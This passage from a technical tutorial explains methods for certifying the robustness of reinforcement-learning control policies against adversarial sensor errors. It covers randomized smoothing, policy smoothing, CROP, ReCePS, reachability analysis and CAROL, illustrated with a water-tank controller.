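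The tank's policy shows both effects when it chooses by vote. At a level of 0.60, the trained policy chooses low. It would switch to off if the reading were 0.15 higher and to high if it were 0.20 lower. The table gives the exact vote shares at that level for four values of σ, and the radius after subtracting the sampling margin for 10,000 copies.

| σ | High | Low | Off | Winner | Certified radius |
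|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 0% | Low | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 91% | 7% | Low | 0.134 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 61% | 23% | Low | 0.097 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 27% | 38% | Off | 0.009 |

With very little noise, the vote is unanimous but the radius is small. The sampling margin limits the radius certified from 10,000 copies to about 2.25σ, even for a policy that always chooses the same action. A σ of 0.5 adds enough noise to change the decision. The averaged policy turns the pump off at a level where the trained policy would have kept it on low, and the certificate applies to the averaged policy's choice.

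Cohen and colleagues found a similar trade-off on ImageNet. With a σ of 0.25, their classifier labelled 67% of unattacked images correctly. Raising σ to 1.0 let them certify 12% of the images at a radius of 3.0, but accuracy on unattacked images fell to 44%.

The best σ also depends on the task and how the network was trained. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Wu and colleagues recommend a σ of 0.01 to 0.03 for almost all their Pong policies. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, some policies trained to be robust kept their score with a σ of 4.0.

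### The certificate covers only the averaged policy

A smoothing certificate applies only to the averaged policy, not to the trained network on its own. Suppose a fault makes the tank's network choose high whenever the level reads between 0.600 and 0.601. With a σ of 0.1, at most 0.4% of the noisy copies fall in that band, so the averaged policy's choice and its radius hardly change. If the operator runs the network without the averaging, an attacker who can bring the reading into the band can set the pump to full power. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, makes the same distinction for classifiers.

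The distinction matters because people sometimes certify one policy and use another. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) trained a network that steers several simulated robots across a shared grid, and used smoothing radii in both training and evaluation. The robots act on the network's direct output, without averaging, so Ahmed presents the radii only as a check on how smoothly the network responds and states that they do not certify the deployed policy.

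Tests against attacks have to target the averaged policy as well. Sun and colleagues attacked their own Freeway policy, which votes over noisy copies of the observation and scores 34 without an attack. A standard attack that ignored the noise reduced the score only to 32. An attack that accounted for the noise, with the same limit on the error, reduced it to 6.6.

Averaging can also make a policy worse at its task. According to Sun and colleagues, earlier smoothed policies earned much less clean reward than the same policies without smoothing, and were hardly more robust under attack. Those policies used networks trained without smoothing. In their work on images, Cohen and colleagues add noise during training too, because a network trained only on clean images has had no exposure to anything like the noisy copies.

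### Running an averaged policy

The controller can apply the certificate to the corrupted reading, as CARRL does with its bounds. If the certified radius around that reading is 0.023 and the error is smaller than that, the averaged policy would have chosen the same action from the correct reading. Watching past actions does not help an adaptive attacker defeat this certificate, because the exact average does not depend on any particular noise draw.

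The main drawback is the amount of computation. CROP runs the network on every noisy copy before each action, so a 100-second tank episode with one action per second and 10,000 copies per action requires a million evaluations. Wu and colleagues report that 10,000 evaluations take 2 to 9 seconds on graphics processors. A policy that slow could not play Pong in real time or control the tank once a second, though a small network with three inputs would run much faster.

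Choosing an action takes fewer noisy copies of the observation than certifying the action does. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies, but only 0.15 seconds to label one with 100. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, uses fewer copies for certification when the question is only whether the radius exceeds a stated value. His method checks the evidence as the copies are drawn and stops once the answer is clear, with the same statistical guarantee. This would suit an operator who already knows the largest sensor error to expect.

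The certificate applies to the exact average, so a controller that acts on a few noisy copies may choose a different action from the certified one. At a tank level of 0.76, 10,000 votes typically certify "off" with a radius of about 0.007. At the same level, a controller that acts on only 100 votes would still choose "low" in about 18% of its decisions, even with correct readings. If an attacker lowered the level reading by 0.007, the controller would choose "low" more than a third of the time.

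Cohen and colleagues' classifier guards against such mistakes by declining to answer when the vote is too close. On ImageNet, it declined 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. They warn that an attacker can make it decline often by adding an error just inside the certified radius.

CROP always takes the action with the highest averaged Q-value, even when it cannot certify that action. Some uncertified steps are unavoidable. Where the averaged policy switches between two actions, their averaged Q-values are equal, so the certified radius is zero no matter how many noisy copies the controller uses.

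## Certifying total reward by adding noise to every reading

An averaged policy runs its network on many noisy copies of each reading, and its certificate covers one action at a time. Kumar and colleagues certify the reward of a whole episode with a simpler method, *policy smoothing*, which adds a single random draw of Gaussian noise to each reading before the policy acts on it. The certificate bounds how far an attacker can lower the total reward, even if the attack changes some of the actions.

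### One noise draw per reading

Once a second, the tank's controller would add independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of its three readings and run the network once. The result is a *noise-injected policy*. It needs hardly any more computation than the trained policy, but the controller has to keep adding noise during operation, as with an averaged policy.

The action is now random even without an attacker, so no action certificate is possible. At a true level of 0.76 with a σ of 0.1, the policy turns the pump off only 54% of the time. But running the pump on low for a second raises the level by only 0.002, and the policy turns the pump off more often the further the level rises above 0.75. The level therefore stays near 0.75, and almost every episode earns the full reward of 100.

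The attacker is adaptive and has a total budget B in the ℓ2 norm. Suppose some outcome of the episode has a probability of at least p when nobody attacks. Kumar and colleagues prove that under any attack within the budget, its probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The outcome can be anything that the full record of the episode determines, such as "the level stayed between 0.20 and 0.80 for all 100 seconds". If p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33. A budget of σ reduces this to 1.33, which corresponds to a probability of 0.91. A budget of 2σ reduces the probability to 0.63, and 3σ reduces it to 0.25.

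The formula has no term for the network, the plant or the number of steps. The plant may have a hidden state, the policy may remember earlier readings, and the actions may be continuous. Many policies act on several recent readings. For these, Kumar and colleagues assume that the attacker can corrupt each reading only when it arrives, not later in the controller's memory. The policy reuses each stored reading with its original error and noise.

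More noise reduces B/σ, but it can also reduce p. With a σ of 0.5, the reading for a nearly full tank would often fall below 0.40, and the policy would set the pump to high. In most episodes, the noise alone would cause the level to rise above 0.80. Kumar and colleagues therefore also add noise during training, as Cohen and colleagues do for images.

### An attacker who watches the pump

The proof for image classifiers assumes that an attack moves the bell curve of noisy inputs without changing its shape. If we treat the tank's 300 readings in an episode as one large image, the assumption holds for errors fixed in advance, but an adaptive attacker can change the curve's shape.

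Suppose the true level is 0.75, the switching point, and σ is 0.1. The operator wants the pump to keep the same setting for two successive seconds, because switching wears out the motor. The choice between low and off is close to a fair coin toss each second, so without an attack the setting stays the same with probability 0.50.

Suppose the attacker has a budget of 0.1. If he has to fix his errors in advance, his best plan is to lower one level reading by 0.071 and raise the other by 0.071, which reduces the probability that the setting stays the same to 0.36. If he can watch the pump, he does better by leaving the first reading alone, then raising the second by 0.1 if the pump is running on low or lowering it by 0.1 if the pump is off. This reduces the probability to 0.16.

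In the second attack, the error depends on the noise in the first reading, which the pump's setting partly reveals. If we plot the first reading's total offset (noise plus error) against the second's, the attack cuts the original bell-shaped cloud in half and slides the halves in opposite directions. The new cloud is not a shifted copy of the original, so the image proof does not apply. Kumar and colleagues use a similar two-step example to show this problem.

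Even so, 0.16 is the limit that the formula gives for this budget, Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.5) − 1). Watching the pump helped the attacker reach this limit but not exceed it.

### Repairing the proof

The proof starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. For every possible record of an episode, we can divide its probability under a given attack by its probability without one. Among all sets of records with the same total probability p without the attack, the attack most lowers the probability of the set made up of the records with the lowest ratios. For an adaptive attacker, this set can have a complicated shape, which makes its probability under attack hard to calculate. Kumar and colleagues simplify the attacker to make the calculation easy.

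The proof first removes any randomness in the attacker's choices. If the attacker picks an error at random, at least one of the possible errors does at least as much damage as the random choice does on average, so he can pick that one instead. Applying this argument at every step produces a deterministic attacker who is at least as strong as the random one.

Given the history and the total offsets, the plant and the policy respond in the same way whether or not part of an offset came from an attacker. Their probabilities therefore cancel in the ratio, leaving only the noise distributions. An attacker with budget left can use it at the last step without weakening the worst case, so we can assume that he uses exactly B.

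The last part of the argument moves the attacker's errors to an earlier step. Suppose the final two errors have lengths of 0.03 and 0.04. With the earlier history held fixed, the worst outcome has a flat boundary in the space of the remaining offsets. Its probability therefore depends only on the combined length of the two errors, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, and not on their directions or how they are divided between the steps. An attacker who puts the whole 0.05 into a single component of the earlier reading produces the same worst-case probability.

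Repeating this step moves the entire budget to one component of the first reading. Comparing two bell curves whose centres are B apart then gives the formula. This *adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma* works because the attacker chooses each error before the controller draws that reading's noise, and Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction. Knowing the earlier noise lets him choose a better direction for his error, but the new noise masks an error of a given length equally well in any direction.

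Putting all the allowed error into the first reading would be a poor attack on most plants. Kumar and colleagues use this attack only to calculate a limit that holds for every combination of plant, policy and attacker.

### A game that attains the limit

The limit is tight, meaning that at least one game reaches it. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which only the good action earns the reward. The policy takes the good action if the first component of its noisy reading is no more than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) above the true value, and the bad action otherwise. Without an attack, the policy succeeds with probability p. An attacker who adds B to that component reduces the probability to exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

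So no formula that uses only p, B and σ can give a stronger guarantee. Improving the certificate requires assumptions about the plant, such as a limit on how much one action can change its state.

The tank shows how much such assumptions could help. If an attacker uses a budget of 0.2 on the first reading, he can change the pump's setting for one second, which alters the level by at most 0.008. If he divides the budget evenly over 100 seconds, he can shift each reading by 0.02, which moves the level at which the tank settles from about 0.75 to about 0.77. Neither attack does much harm, but the certificate must also hold for a plant whose first reading determines the total reward, so it is loose for the tank. For the same reason, it gives no useful guarantee for a full-length game of Pong.

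### Estimating the reward from sampled episodes

The probability p is unknown, so Kumar and colleagues estimate it by running 10,000 episodes with noise and no attacker. For tasks with only two outcomes, they estimate p as the share of successful episodes minus a margin for sampling error. These tasks include their shortened version of Pong, which ends when either player scores, and Mountain Car, in which a car either reaches the top of a hill in time or does not.

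The tank's reward can be any whole number from 0 to 100. The average reward is the probability of earning at least 1, plus the probability of earning at least 2, and so on up to 100. We can apply the theorem to each of these probabilities and add up the results. Kumar and colleagues use the same idea for rewards of any size, with an integral in place of the sum.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a single margin that holds for all thresholds at once, √(ln(2/α)/(2m)), where m is the number of episodes and α is the accepted chance of error. For 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.0136. The Clopper–Pearson method treats one threshold at a time and uses the exact distribution of the number of successes. Its margin is much narrower when nearly every episode succeeds.

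Suppose all 10,000 of the tank's episodes earn 100. The first method gives a p of at least 0.9864, and the second gives at least 0.9997, because if p were any lower, 10,000 perfect episodes would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. A single Clopper–Pearson test is enough because an episode that earns 100 also passes every lower threshold. The table shows the certified average reward for a σ of 0.1.

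| Budget B | Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6 | 99.97 |
| 0.1 | 88.7 | 99.2 |
| 0.2 | 58.3 | 92.4 |
| 0.3 | 21.5 | 66.7 |

The two estimates of p differ by little more than 0.01, but Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1, so they correspond to 2.21 and 3.43 standard deviations. The choice of method can therefore change the certified attack budget by as much as 1.2σ.

When rewards vary, the Clopper–Pearson method needs a separate test for each threshold, and the tests must split the accepted chance of error. Kumar and colleagues did this for cartpole, which gives a reward of 1 for each of up to 200 steps. They estimated the probability of earning each step's reward with 99.975% confidence, so that all 200 estimates hold together with 95% confidence. At that confidence, p would be about 0.9992 even if every sampled run earned the reward. They report slightly better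 certificates than the other method gives.

Noise can protect a plant that would otherwise fail. Without noise, an attacker needs a budget of about 0.15 to drive the tank from 0.76 past its upper limit with certainty. With σ = 0.1 and the same perfect record, the noise-injected policy is certified to complete a perfect episode with 97% probability against that budget.

Most of the computation happens before the policy is put into operation. Kumar and colleagues needed about 1.4 seconds per episode of Freeway, or nearly four hours for 10,000 episodes. All the cartpole episodes at one noise level took less than 35 minutes. On a physical tank, 10,000 episodes of 100 seconds each would take more than 11 days, so an operator would probably use a simulator. The certificate would then depend on how closely the simulator matched the tank.

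### CROP's bounds for a whole episode

Wu and colleagues' CROP-GRE, part of CROP, certifies the same kind of noise-injected policy, but with a bound ε on the error at each step. Over H steps, errors within this bound use a total budget of at most ε√H. For the tank, this is 0.1 when ε is 0.01.

CROP's *expectation bound* starts from the average clean reward and subtracts

ε√H × √(2/π) × (Jmax − Jmin)/σ,

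where Jmin and Jmax are the lowest and highest total rewards the task allows. For the tank with a σ of 0.1, this subtracts about 80 and leaves a certified average of 20. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives 99.2 for the same budget, or 88.7 with the wider sampling margin. The expectation bound is so much lower because it uses only the average and the range of the rewards. It makes no use of the fact that every sampled episode was perfect.

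The *percentile bound* uses more of the distribution. Wu and colleagues bound the p-th percentile of the reward under attack with a lower percentile of the clean reward, p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ). If ε√H equals σ, the bound on the median is the 16th percentile of the clean reward. For example, if 84% of clean episodes earn at least 90, at least half of attacked episodes do too. Because the tank has a perfect record, its certified median is 100. In Wu and colleagues' tests on Atari games, this bound was much closer than the expectation bound to the rewards that policies earned under attack.

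The percentile bound stops working when the errors are too large. With 10,000 episodes, percentiles below about 0.03% cannot be estimated at 95% confidence, so the median cannot be certified once ε√H exceeds about 3.4σ. Wu and colleagues report such a limit on ε for every σ, and it rises with σ.

CROP's proof of the expectation bound does not cover an adaptive attacker. It treats the total reward as a function of a list of errors, one for each step, and averages this function over the noise while keeping the list fixed. The proof does not cover even an attacker whose error depends only on the current state, because earlier noise affects that state through the policy's actions. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, also describe CROP as limited to non-adaptive attackers.

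Both bounds still hold against adaptive attackers, as the theorem of Kumar and colleagues implies. The theorem also implies that an attack can raise a probability p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + B/σ). Applying this limit to the probability that the reward is below a given value gives exactly CROP's percentile bound. For the average, the theorem limits the loss to half of what CROP subtracts, because CROP again uses a Lipschitz constant twice as large as necessary. With the theorem's limit, the tank's certified average would be 60 instead of 20.

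### ReCePS and distances between distributions

ReCePS describes an attack by its effect on the probabilities of whole episodes. Let P be the distribution of episodes without an attack and Q the distribution with one. An *f-divergence* measures how far apart they are:

D(Q‖P) = the average over P of f(Q/P).

Here f is a convex function (one whose graph never bends downwards) with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when the attack changes nothing. Different choices of f give different measures. For example, f(x) = ½|x − 1| gives the *total variation distance*, which is the largest change in the probability of any outcome.

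The set of distributions that an attacker can produce is too complicated to search directly. Mu and colleagues replace it with a larger set, which contains every distribution within a certain divergence of P. The lowest average reward in the larger set cannot exceed the lowest in the smaller one, so the bound remains sound. The larger set is also convex, which makes it possible to replace the search over distributions with a *dual* problem that has only two unknown numbers, η and ν. The task is to make this expression as large as possible:

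ν × [η − the average over P of f*(η + d − J/ν)].

Here ν must be positive, J is an episode's total reward, d is the permitted divergence, and f*(x) is the largest value of xy − f(y) over all positive y.

Any choice of the two numbers gives a valid lower bound, so Mu and colleagues choose them using 1,000 sampled episodes. They then calculate the bound from 10,000 new episodes, using Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error at a 99% confidence level.

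Applying this requires converting the attacker's budget into a divergence. Mu and colleagues do so by placing the whole budget on one component of the first reading. Li and colleagues, who build on ReCePS, describe this as an assumption that the attacker perturbs only the initial state. But the certificate covers errors at every step, because the theorem of Kumar and colleagues shows that no adaptive attack within the same budget can produce a larger divergence.

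ReCePS also covers other norms. For a budget in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the errors' absolute values, Mu and colleagues use the total variation distance. Li and colleagues prove that this distance is at most 2Φ(B/(2σ)) − 1, or 0.38 when B equals σ. With a perfect record, the tank's certified average reward would then be about 62.

This is weaker than the existing result. An error's ℓ2 norm is never larger than its ℓ1 norm, which Li and colleagues use in their proof, so any certificate for an ℓ2 budget also holds for an ℓ1 budget of the same size. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues therefore gives the tank 99.2.

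The extension to attacks on actions is new. The attacker may directly change a limited number of the policy's actions, and the defense makes the policy sometimes take a wrong action. But this certificate does not cover errors in observations.

### Whether ReCePS gives tighter bounds

For ℓ2 budgets, Mu and colleagues use the *hockey-stick divergence*, which has an adjustable parameter. They report higher certified rewards than policy smoothing at larger budgets, especially in Freeway, though the gap narrows as σ grows. They attribute the gap to the information Kumar and colleagues lose by dividing the reward into thresholds.

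That can be true only of how each method handles a limited sample. The one-step game can be changed so that its reward has any clean distribution we like and falls steadily as the noisy reading rises. An attacker who adds B to the reading then reaches Kumar and colleagues' limit at every threshold at once. So if the clean distribution is known exactly and the thresholds are fine enough, no sound method can get a higher bound from the same information. Any improvement would have to come from a smaller sampling margin or avoiding coarse thresholds.

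The dual problem could also overstate the guaranteed reward. For the divergences that Mu and colleagues use with observation errors, the two unknown numbers must satisfy a condition for every possible episode, including episodes worse than any in the sample. The published algorithm solves the problem from the sampled rewards, so its bound may be too high unless the calculation also includes the lowest reward the task allows. In the tank example, where every sampled episode earned 100, the dual without that lowest reward would return 100 for any budget. This error would matter most at large budgets, where Mu and colleagues report their largest gains.

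### A score that penalizes bad episodes

An average can hide rare disasters. For a budget of 0.1, the tank's certified average of 99.2 is consistent with an attack that ruins 0.75% of episodes completely and leaves the others perfect. Li and colleagues instead certify the *exponential utility* of the total reward R,

U = (1/β) × ln(the average of e^(βR)),

where β is negative for a risk-averse operator. When β is close to zero, U is approximately the average reward plus β/2 times its variance, so a more negative β penalizes variation more heavily. The method is otherwise like ReCePS, with e^(βR) in place of the reward in the dual problem.

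The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. If we rescale the tank's reward to run from 0 to 1 and an attack ruins 0.75% of episodes, a β of −0.6 gives a utility of 0.990, barely below the average reward of 0.992. A β of −10 gives 0.49, because the few ruined episodes dominate the utility. Li and colleagues tested values between −0.1 and −0.6 on rescaled rewards, so how strongly those values penalize bad episodes depends on the scaling they used.

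A certified utility limits the probability of a bad episode. If U is at least u, the probability of a reward of r or less is at most e^(β(u − r)). With a β of −10 and a certified utility of 0.9, at most 1.8% of attacked episodes can earn 0.5 or less. A certified average of 0.9 would allow up to 20%. With a β of −0.6, the formula gives a limit of 79%, so a mildly risk-averse certificate adds little protection against rare failures.

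The theorem of Kumar and colleagues can provide the same kind of information, because it bounds the probability of reaching every reward threshold. An operator can calculate an average, a percentile or an exponential utility from these bounds. The resulting utility is the best that can be guaranteed without assumptions about the plant, since the modified one-step game attains it.

Li and colleagues tested their certificate on cartpole, a machine-maintenance problem and Lunar Lander, in which the policy lands a simulated spacecraft. For Lunar Lander, they used a σ of 0.05 and budgets of up to 1, which is 20 times σ. Even if an outcome has a clean probability of 0.9999, its certified probability is only 0.10 at a budget of 0.25 and almost zero at a budget of 1. Near the top of that range, a sound bound based only on clean rewards would be close to the lowest possible score for every policy.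 Li and colleagues report that risk-averse training raises the certified bounds mainly at larger budgets, so those results need an independent check.

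## Certifying total reward by following every possible trajectory

The reward certificates in the previous section make no assumptions about the plant, so they must allow for one in which a single bad reading ruins the episode. Other methods use the plant itself, or a model of it, to work out everything that could happen during an attack.

In the simplest case, the environment is deterministic and the error bound ε is below the certified radius at every step of the clean trajectory (the sequence of states without an attack). The attack then cannot change any action, so the policy earns the same total reward as it would without the attack.

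This argument fails for the tank. Starting from 0.76, the level falls to 0.750 and then alternates between 0.750 and 0.748 as the pump switches off and on. At 0.750, lowering the reading by any amount changes the pump's setting, so the certified radius there is zero. Any controller that holds a level near a switching point has this problem. Once one action can change, the tank may reach levels it never visits on the clean trajectory, and the radii calculated so far do not apply to those levels.

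### Searching a tree of trajectories

CROP-LoRE, the third part of Wu and colleagues' CROP, calculates radii for these new states as well and certifies the averaged policy. At each state, it uses the radii for the lower-ranked actions to list the actions that an attacker might cause with a given ε.

The search starts at the initial state, tries every action on the list, and repeats this at each new state until it reaches the horizon H. The certificate is the lowest total reward among the completed trajectories. This lower bound is sound because each list includes every action that a permitted error can cause, though it may also include others. The bound also holds against adaptive attackers, because each list covers every permitted error at that state, however the attacker chooses it.

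To cover a range of error sizes, the search starts at ε = 0 and follows the clean trajectory. It puts each action that is not yet possible into a queue, ordered by the error size at which the action becomes possible. The smallest error size in the queue is the next critical ε. The search raises ε to this value, explores the new branch and updates the lowest reward. The lowest reward can't change between two critical values, so the search skips the values in between.

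For the tank, we can use the trained policy's exact switching points instead of estimated radii. If the attacker corrupts only the level reading, a search from 0.76 gives these results:

| Per-step bound ε | Certified total reward |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | 100 |
| Above 0.05, up to 0.052 | 60 |
| Above 0.052, up to 0.36 | 21 |

At an ε just above 0.05, the attacker can keep the pump running when the level is 0.800, which raises the level to 0.802. The pump then switches off whatever the attacker does, so the tank is outside its limits only every other second. At an ε above 0.052, the attacker can keep it outside permanently. These results are the true worst cases. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues guarantees an average reward of only about 6 at an ε of 0.05, for a noise-injected policy with a σ of 0.1 and 10,000 perfect sampled episodes.

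With an ε of 0.02, the attacker can choose between low and off at nearly every level he can reach, so the 100-second episode has more than 10^29 possible trajectories. But they pass through only 22 different levels. The search can store the results for states it has already examined, so it can cover every trajectory by examining about 1,100 combinations of level and time.

Pruning saves more work in tasks without negative rewards. If a partial trajectory has already earned as much as the worst complete one found so far, continuing it cannot lower the bound, so the search abandons it. To allow this in one of their Atari tests, Wu and colleagues scored a loss as zero instead of a negative number. They also suggest using known attacks to find low-reward trajectories, so that pruning can begin sooner.

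The running time is of the order of

H × S × (log S + A × T),

where S is the number of states explored, A is the number of actions, and T is the time needed to average the network's outputs at one state. In the worst case, S grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Wu and colleagues therefore consider the method unsuitable for long horizons or large sets of actions.

The Atari searches covered 200 steps and the cartpole searches only 10, although a full cartpole episode lasts 200. Cartpole gives a reward at every step, so partial trajectories reach the lowest total only near the end, and so pruning removes little. Some searches took a few hours and others four to five days.

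Where the search was feasible, its bounds were often exact. Over a wide range of ε, the certified reward equalled the reward the policy earned under an actual attack. In Pong, however, the search could certify a reward above zero only with a small σ and small errors.

The search has to return to earlier states and try different actions, so it needs a simulator that can go back to a saved state, though it doesn't need the plant's equations. A physical tank can't do this. The plant must also be deterministic, which Wu and colleagues ensured in the Atari games by fixing the random seed. If the tank's customers drew water at random, a search with one seed would cover only one pattern of demand. The certificate also applies to only one initial state.

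Another weakness is that the overall statistical confidence can be low. Wu and colleagues accept a 5% chance of error at each state, which gives an overall confidence of 0.95^N, where N is the number of explored states at which the attacker could disturb the reading. Their attack model allows an error at every step, although they expect N to be small because real attackers can usually disturb only a few steps. For the 22 tank levels, the overall confidence would be only 32%.

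Dividing the 5% among the 22 states restores 95% confidence and widens the sampling margin only from 0.012 to 0.017. The search would need a preset limit on the number of states.

### Following a box of states

A tree search cannot try every position of a continuously variable valve, so *reachability analysis* follows sets of states instead of individual ones. The simplest set is a box, which has an interval for each state variable. Widening the box by ε gives a box of possible readings, and the layer-by-layer bounds turn that into a box of actions. The plant's equations then turn the states and actions into a box of next states, and the process repeats.

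The *reachable set* at each step contains every state the plant could be in at that point. Calculating it exactly is usually impractical, so the boxes enclose it. If all 100 boxes for the tank lie between 0.20 and 0.80, the reward is certain to be 100. For other rewards, adding up the lowest reward in each box gives a sound lower bound. The certificate is deterministic, and it covers adaptive attackers because the calculation allows for every possible new error at each step.

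Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, developed a method of this kind for plants with linear equations:

- next state = A·x + B·u + c + ω
- reading = C·x + ν

Here x is the state, u is the action, A, B and C are known matrices, and c is a known outside influence. The disturbance ω acts on the plant, and ν is the sensor error. We need to know only the limits of ω and ν, so one certificate can cover both false readings and a pump that delivers slightly too much or too little.

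### The dependency problem

Boxes can grow even when the plant is stable. Suppose we give the tank a continuously variable valve and a controller that aims for a level of 0.50. At each step, the controller removes half of the deviation it measures. If x is the true deviation and δ is the error in the reading, the next deviation is

x′ = x − 0.5(x + δ).

Let both x and δ start within ±0.01. The equation simplifies to x′ = 0.5x − 0.5δ, so the magnitude of x′ is at most 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01. The true deviation therefore never exceeds 0.01, however long the attack lasts.

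A calculation with boxes gives a very different result. If x lies within ±w, the reading lies within ±(w + 0.01) and the correction within ±0.5(w + 0.01). Treating the state and the correction as independent means adding their half-widths, so the next half-width is

w + 0.5(w + 0.01) = 1.5w + 0.005.

Starting from 0.01, the half-width grows to 0.020, 0.035 and 0.0575 over the first three steps. After 7 steps it is 0.33, so the box extends beyond the permitted range of 0.20 to 0.80. After 20 steps it is about 66, while the full span of the level instrument is 1.

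The box grows because it includes combinations that cannot occur, such as a high level together with the correction for a low one. The same loss of information makes interval bounds loose inside a network, but here it compounds at every step. The problem is especially severe for controllers that stabilize a plant, because their actions oppose the deviation and the box calculation leaves out this cancellation.

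Everett and colleagues avoid much of this growth by keeping track of how the actions depend on the readings. Linear relaxation gives an upper and a lower formula for each action in terms of the readings. To find the highest possible level, the method uses the upper formula for an action that raises the level and the lower formula for one that reduces it. It substitutes these into the plant's equation before maximizing, so that terms can cancel.

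For the tank's controller, the formula is exact and the half-width stays at 0.01. A real network's upper and lower formulas would differ. If its correction always stayed within 0.002 of half the measured deviation, the next half-width would be 0.5w + 0.007, so the box would settle at a half-width of 0.014 instead of growing without limit.

Everett and colleagues also divide the initial set into smaller pieces, follow each separately and combine the results. One version simulates random starting points and splits the piece whose calculated set extends furthest beyond the simulated states. This works best with few state variables. But splitting does not reduce the new sensor error added at each step, so even if the tank started exactly at its target, the simple box calculation would reach a half-width of about 33 after 20 steps.

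Everett and colleagues report bounds that are five times less conservative than those from an earlier method, with 150 times less computation. The earlier method used semidefinite programming, a more computationally demanding kind of optimization. They tested their method on a system with 270 state variables and, separately, on a simulated quadrotor with disturbances and noise. The 270-variable result shows that the method can handle many variables, but it is not evidence that a learned policy with camera input would be as easy to certify.

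### Sets that keep more information

Keeping the link between readings and actions does not preserve relationships among the state variables. For example, a plant may have two variables that swing like a pendulum, so that each step rotates the state by 45 degrees. If a new upright box is drawn around the rotated square box at each step, the new box is √2 times as wide as the previous one. After 20 steps, the box is 1,024 times its original width, although the true set has only rotated.

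A *zonotope* avoids this growth. It is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding a list of directions, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. A linear plant transforms the centre and directions exactly, so a rotated zonotope still fits the true set. If a state and an action depend on the same sensor error, they can share its multiplier, so their effects can cancel. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) represents states and actions with zonotopes and preserves these dependencies when combining them.

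The extra precision takes more computation because each new sensor error needs its own direction. Three sensors add 300 directions over 100 steps, and the bends in the network's activation functions add more. Merging directions limits the computation but makes the set larger.

*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes another approach, *one-shot reachability*, which calculates the reachable set after several steps directly from the initial set, without computing a set at each step in between. With linear relaxation, terms from different steps can then cancel, but the calculation has to handle several copies of the network at once. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) also describes a trade-off between computation and tight bounds. In both papers' equations, the policy reads the true state, so certifying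 it against sensor errors would require adding an error to its input at each step.

Uncertainty about the initial state differs from sensor error. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) calculates reachable sets for a plant whose initial state is known only to within a given radius. With the tank's corrective controller, an initial deviation halves at each step and has almost disappeared after ten steps, but repeated sensor errors can keep the level 0.01 from its target indefinitely.

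*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, an older technique, to controllers without access to the exact state. The technique works backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which the worst disturbance could lead to them. The computation usually uses a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

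### Learning a model of the plant

Reachability analysis needs the plant's equations, which are often unavailable in reinforcement learning. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) therefore trains a second network to predict the next state and reward. Its method, CAROL, follows boxes through the policy and this learned model.

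Each calculation starts from one sampled state. At every step, CAROL widens the box of states by ε, bounds the actions, and uses the model to bound the next states and the reward. It then widens the result by a margin for the model's error and adds the lowest possible reward to the total. It repeats the calculation for N sampled starting states and averages the totals. The final figure accounts for the worst attack but only averages over the plant's random disturbances, because CAROL samples them instead of assuming the worst ones.

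Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step task in which the next state is s + a plus random noise, the reward is s + a, and the policy sets a equal to its reading of s. The true state starts at 1, and each reading can be wrong by up to 0.5. The average clean reward is 6, and the boxes give a lower bound of 4, which is the true worst case. The bound is exact because a higher state leads to a higher action and their effects add up, whereas in the tank example the two effects oppose each other.

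The model's error also affects the guarantee. Yang and colleagues choose a margin that covers the error at a single step with probability 1 − δE. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true worst-case reward is at least

R̂ − √(V/(δN)) − [1 − (1 − δE)^H] × C.

Here R̂ is CAROL's average, V is the variance of the sampled totals, and C limits how far a total can be wrong when the model's error exceeds the margin. The experiments set δE to 0.1, so the margin covers the model's error at each step with a probability of at least 0.9. For a ten-step calculation, the guaranteed probability of covering every step is only 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the theorem subtracts about 65% of C.

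The published formula gives too small a value for C because it multiplies the error at each step by LE × Lπ, where LE and Lπ limit how fast the model's prediction and the policy's action can change with their inputs. The correct factor is LE × (1 + Lπ), because an error in the state affects the next state directly as well as through the policy's action. For example, an error in the tank's level carries over to the next second even if the valve never moves.

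For the tank's corrective controller, LE is 1 and Lπ is 0.5, so the factor rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The simple boxes grow at the same rate because limits on rates of change, like the boxes, ignore cancellation. Over 20 steps, the correction makes C about 370 times larger.

Yang and colleagues report R̂ as the certified reward, before either subtraction. With their 25 starting states and a δ of 0.05, the first subtraction alone would be about 0.9 standard deviations of the sampled totals. The theorem also assumes that the error margin is equally reliable for every state and action, but Yang and colleagues measure it on recorded data, and an attacker could drive the plant into states that are rare in those data. The reported values are therefore useful for comparing policies, but they are not complete certificates for the simulated robots.

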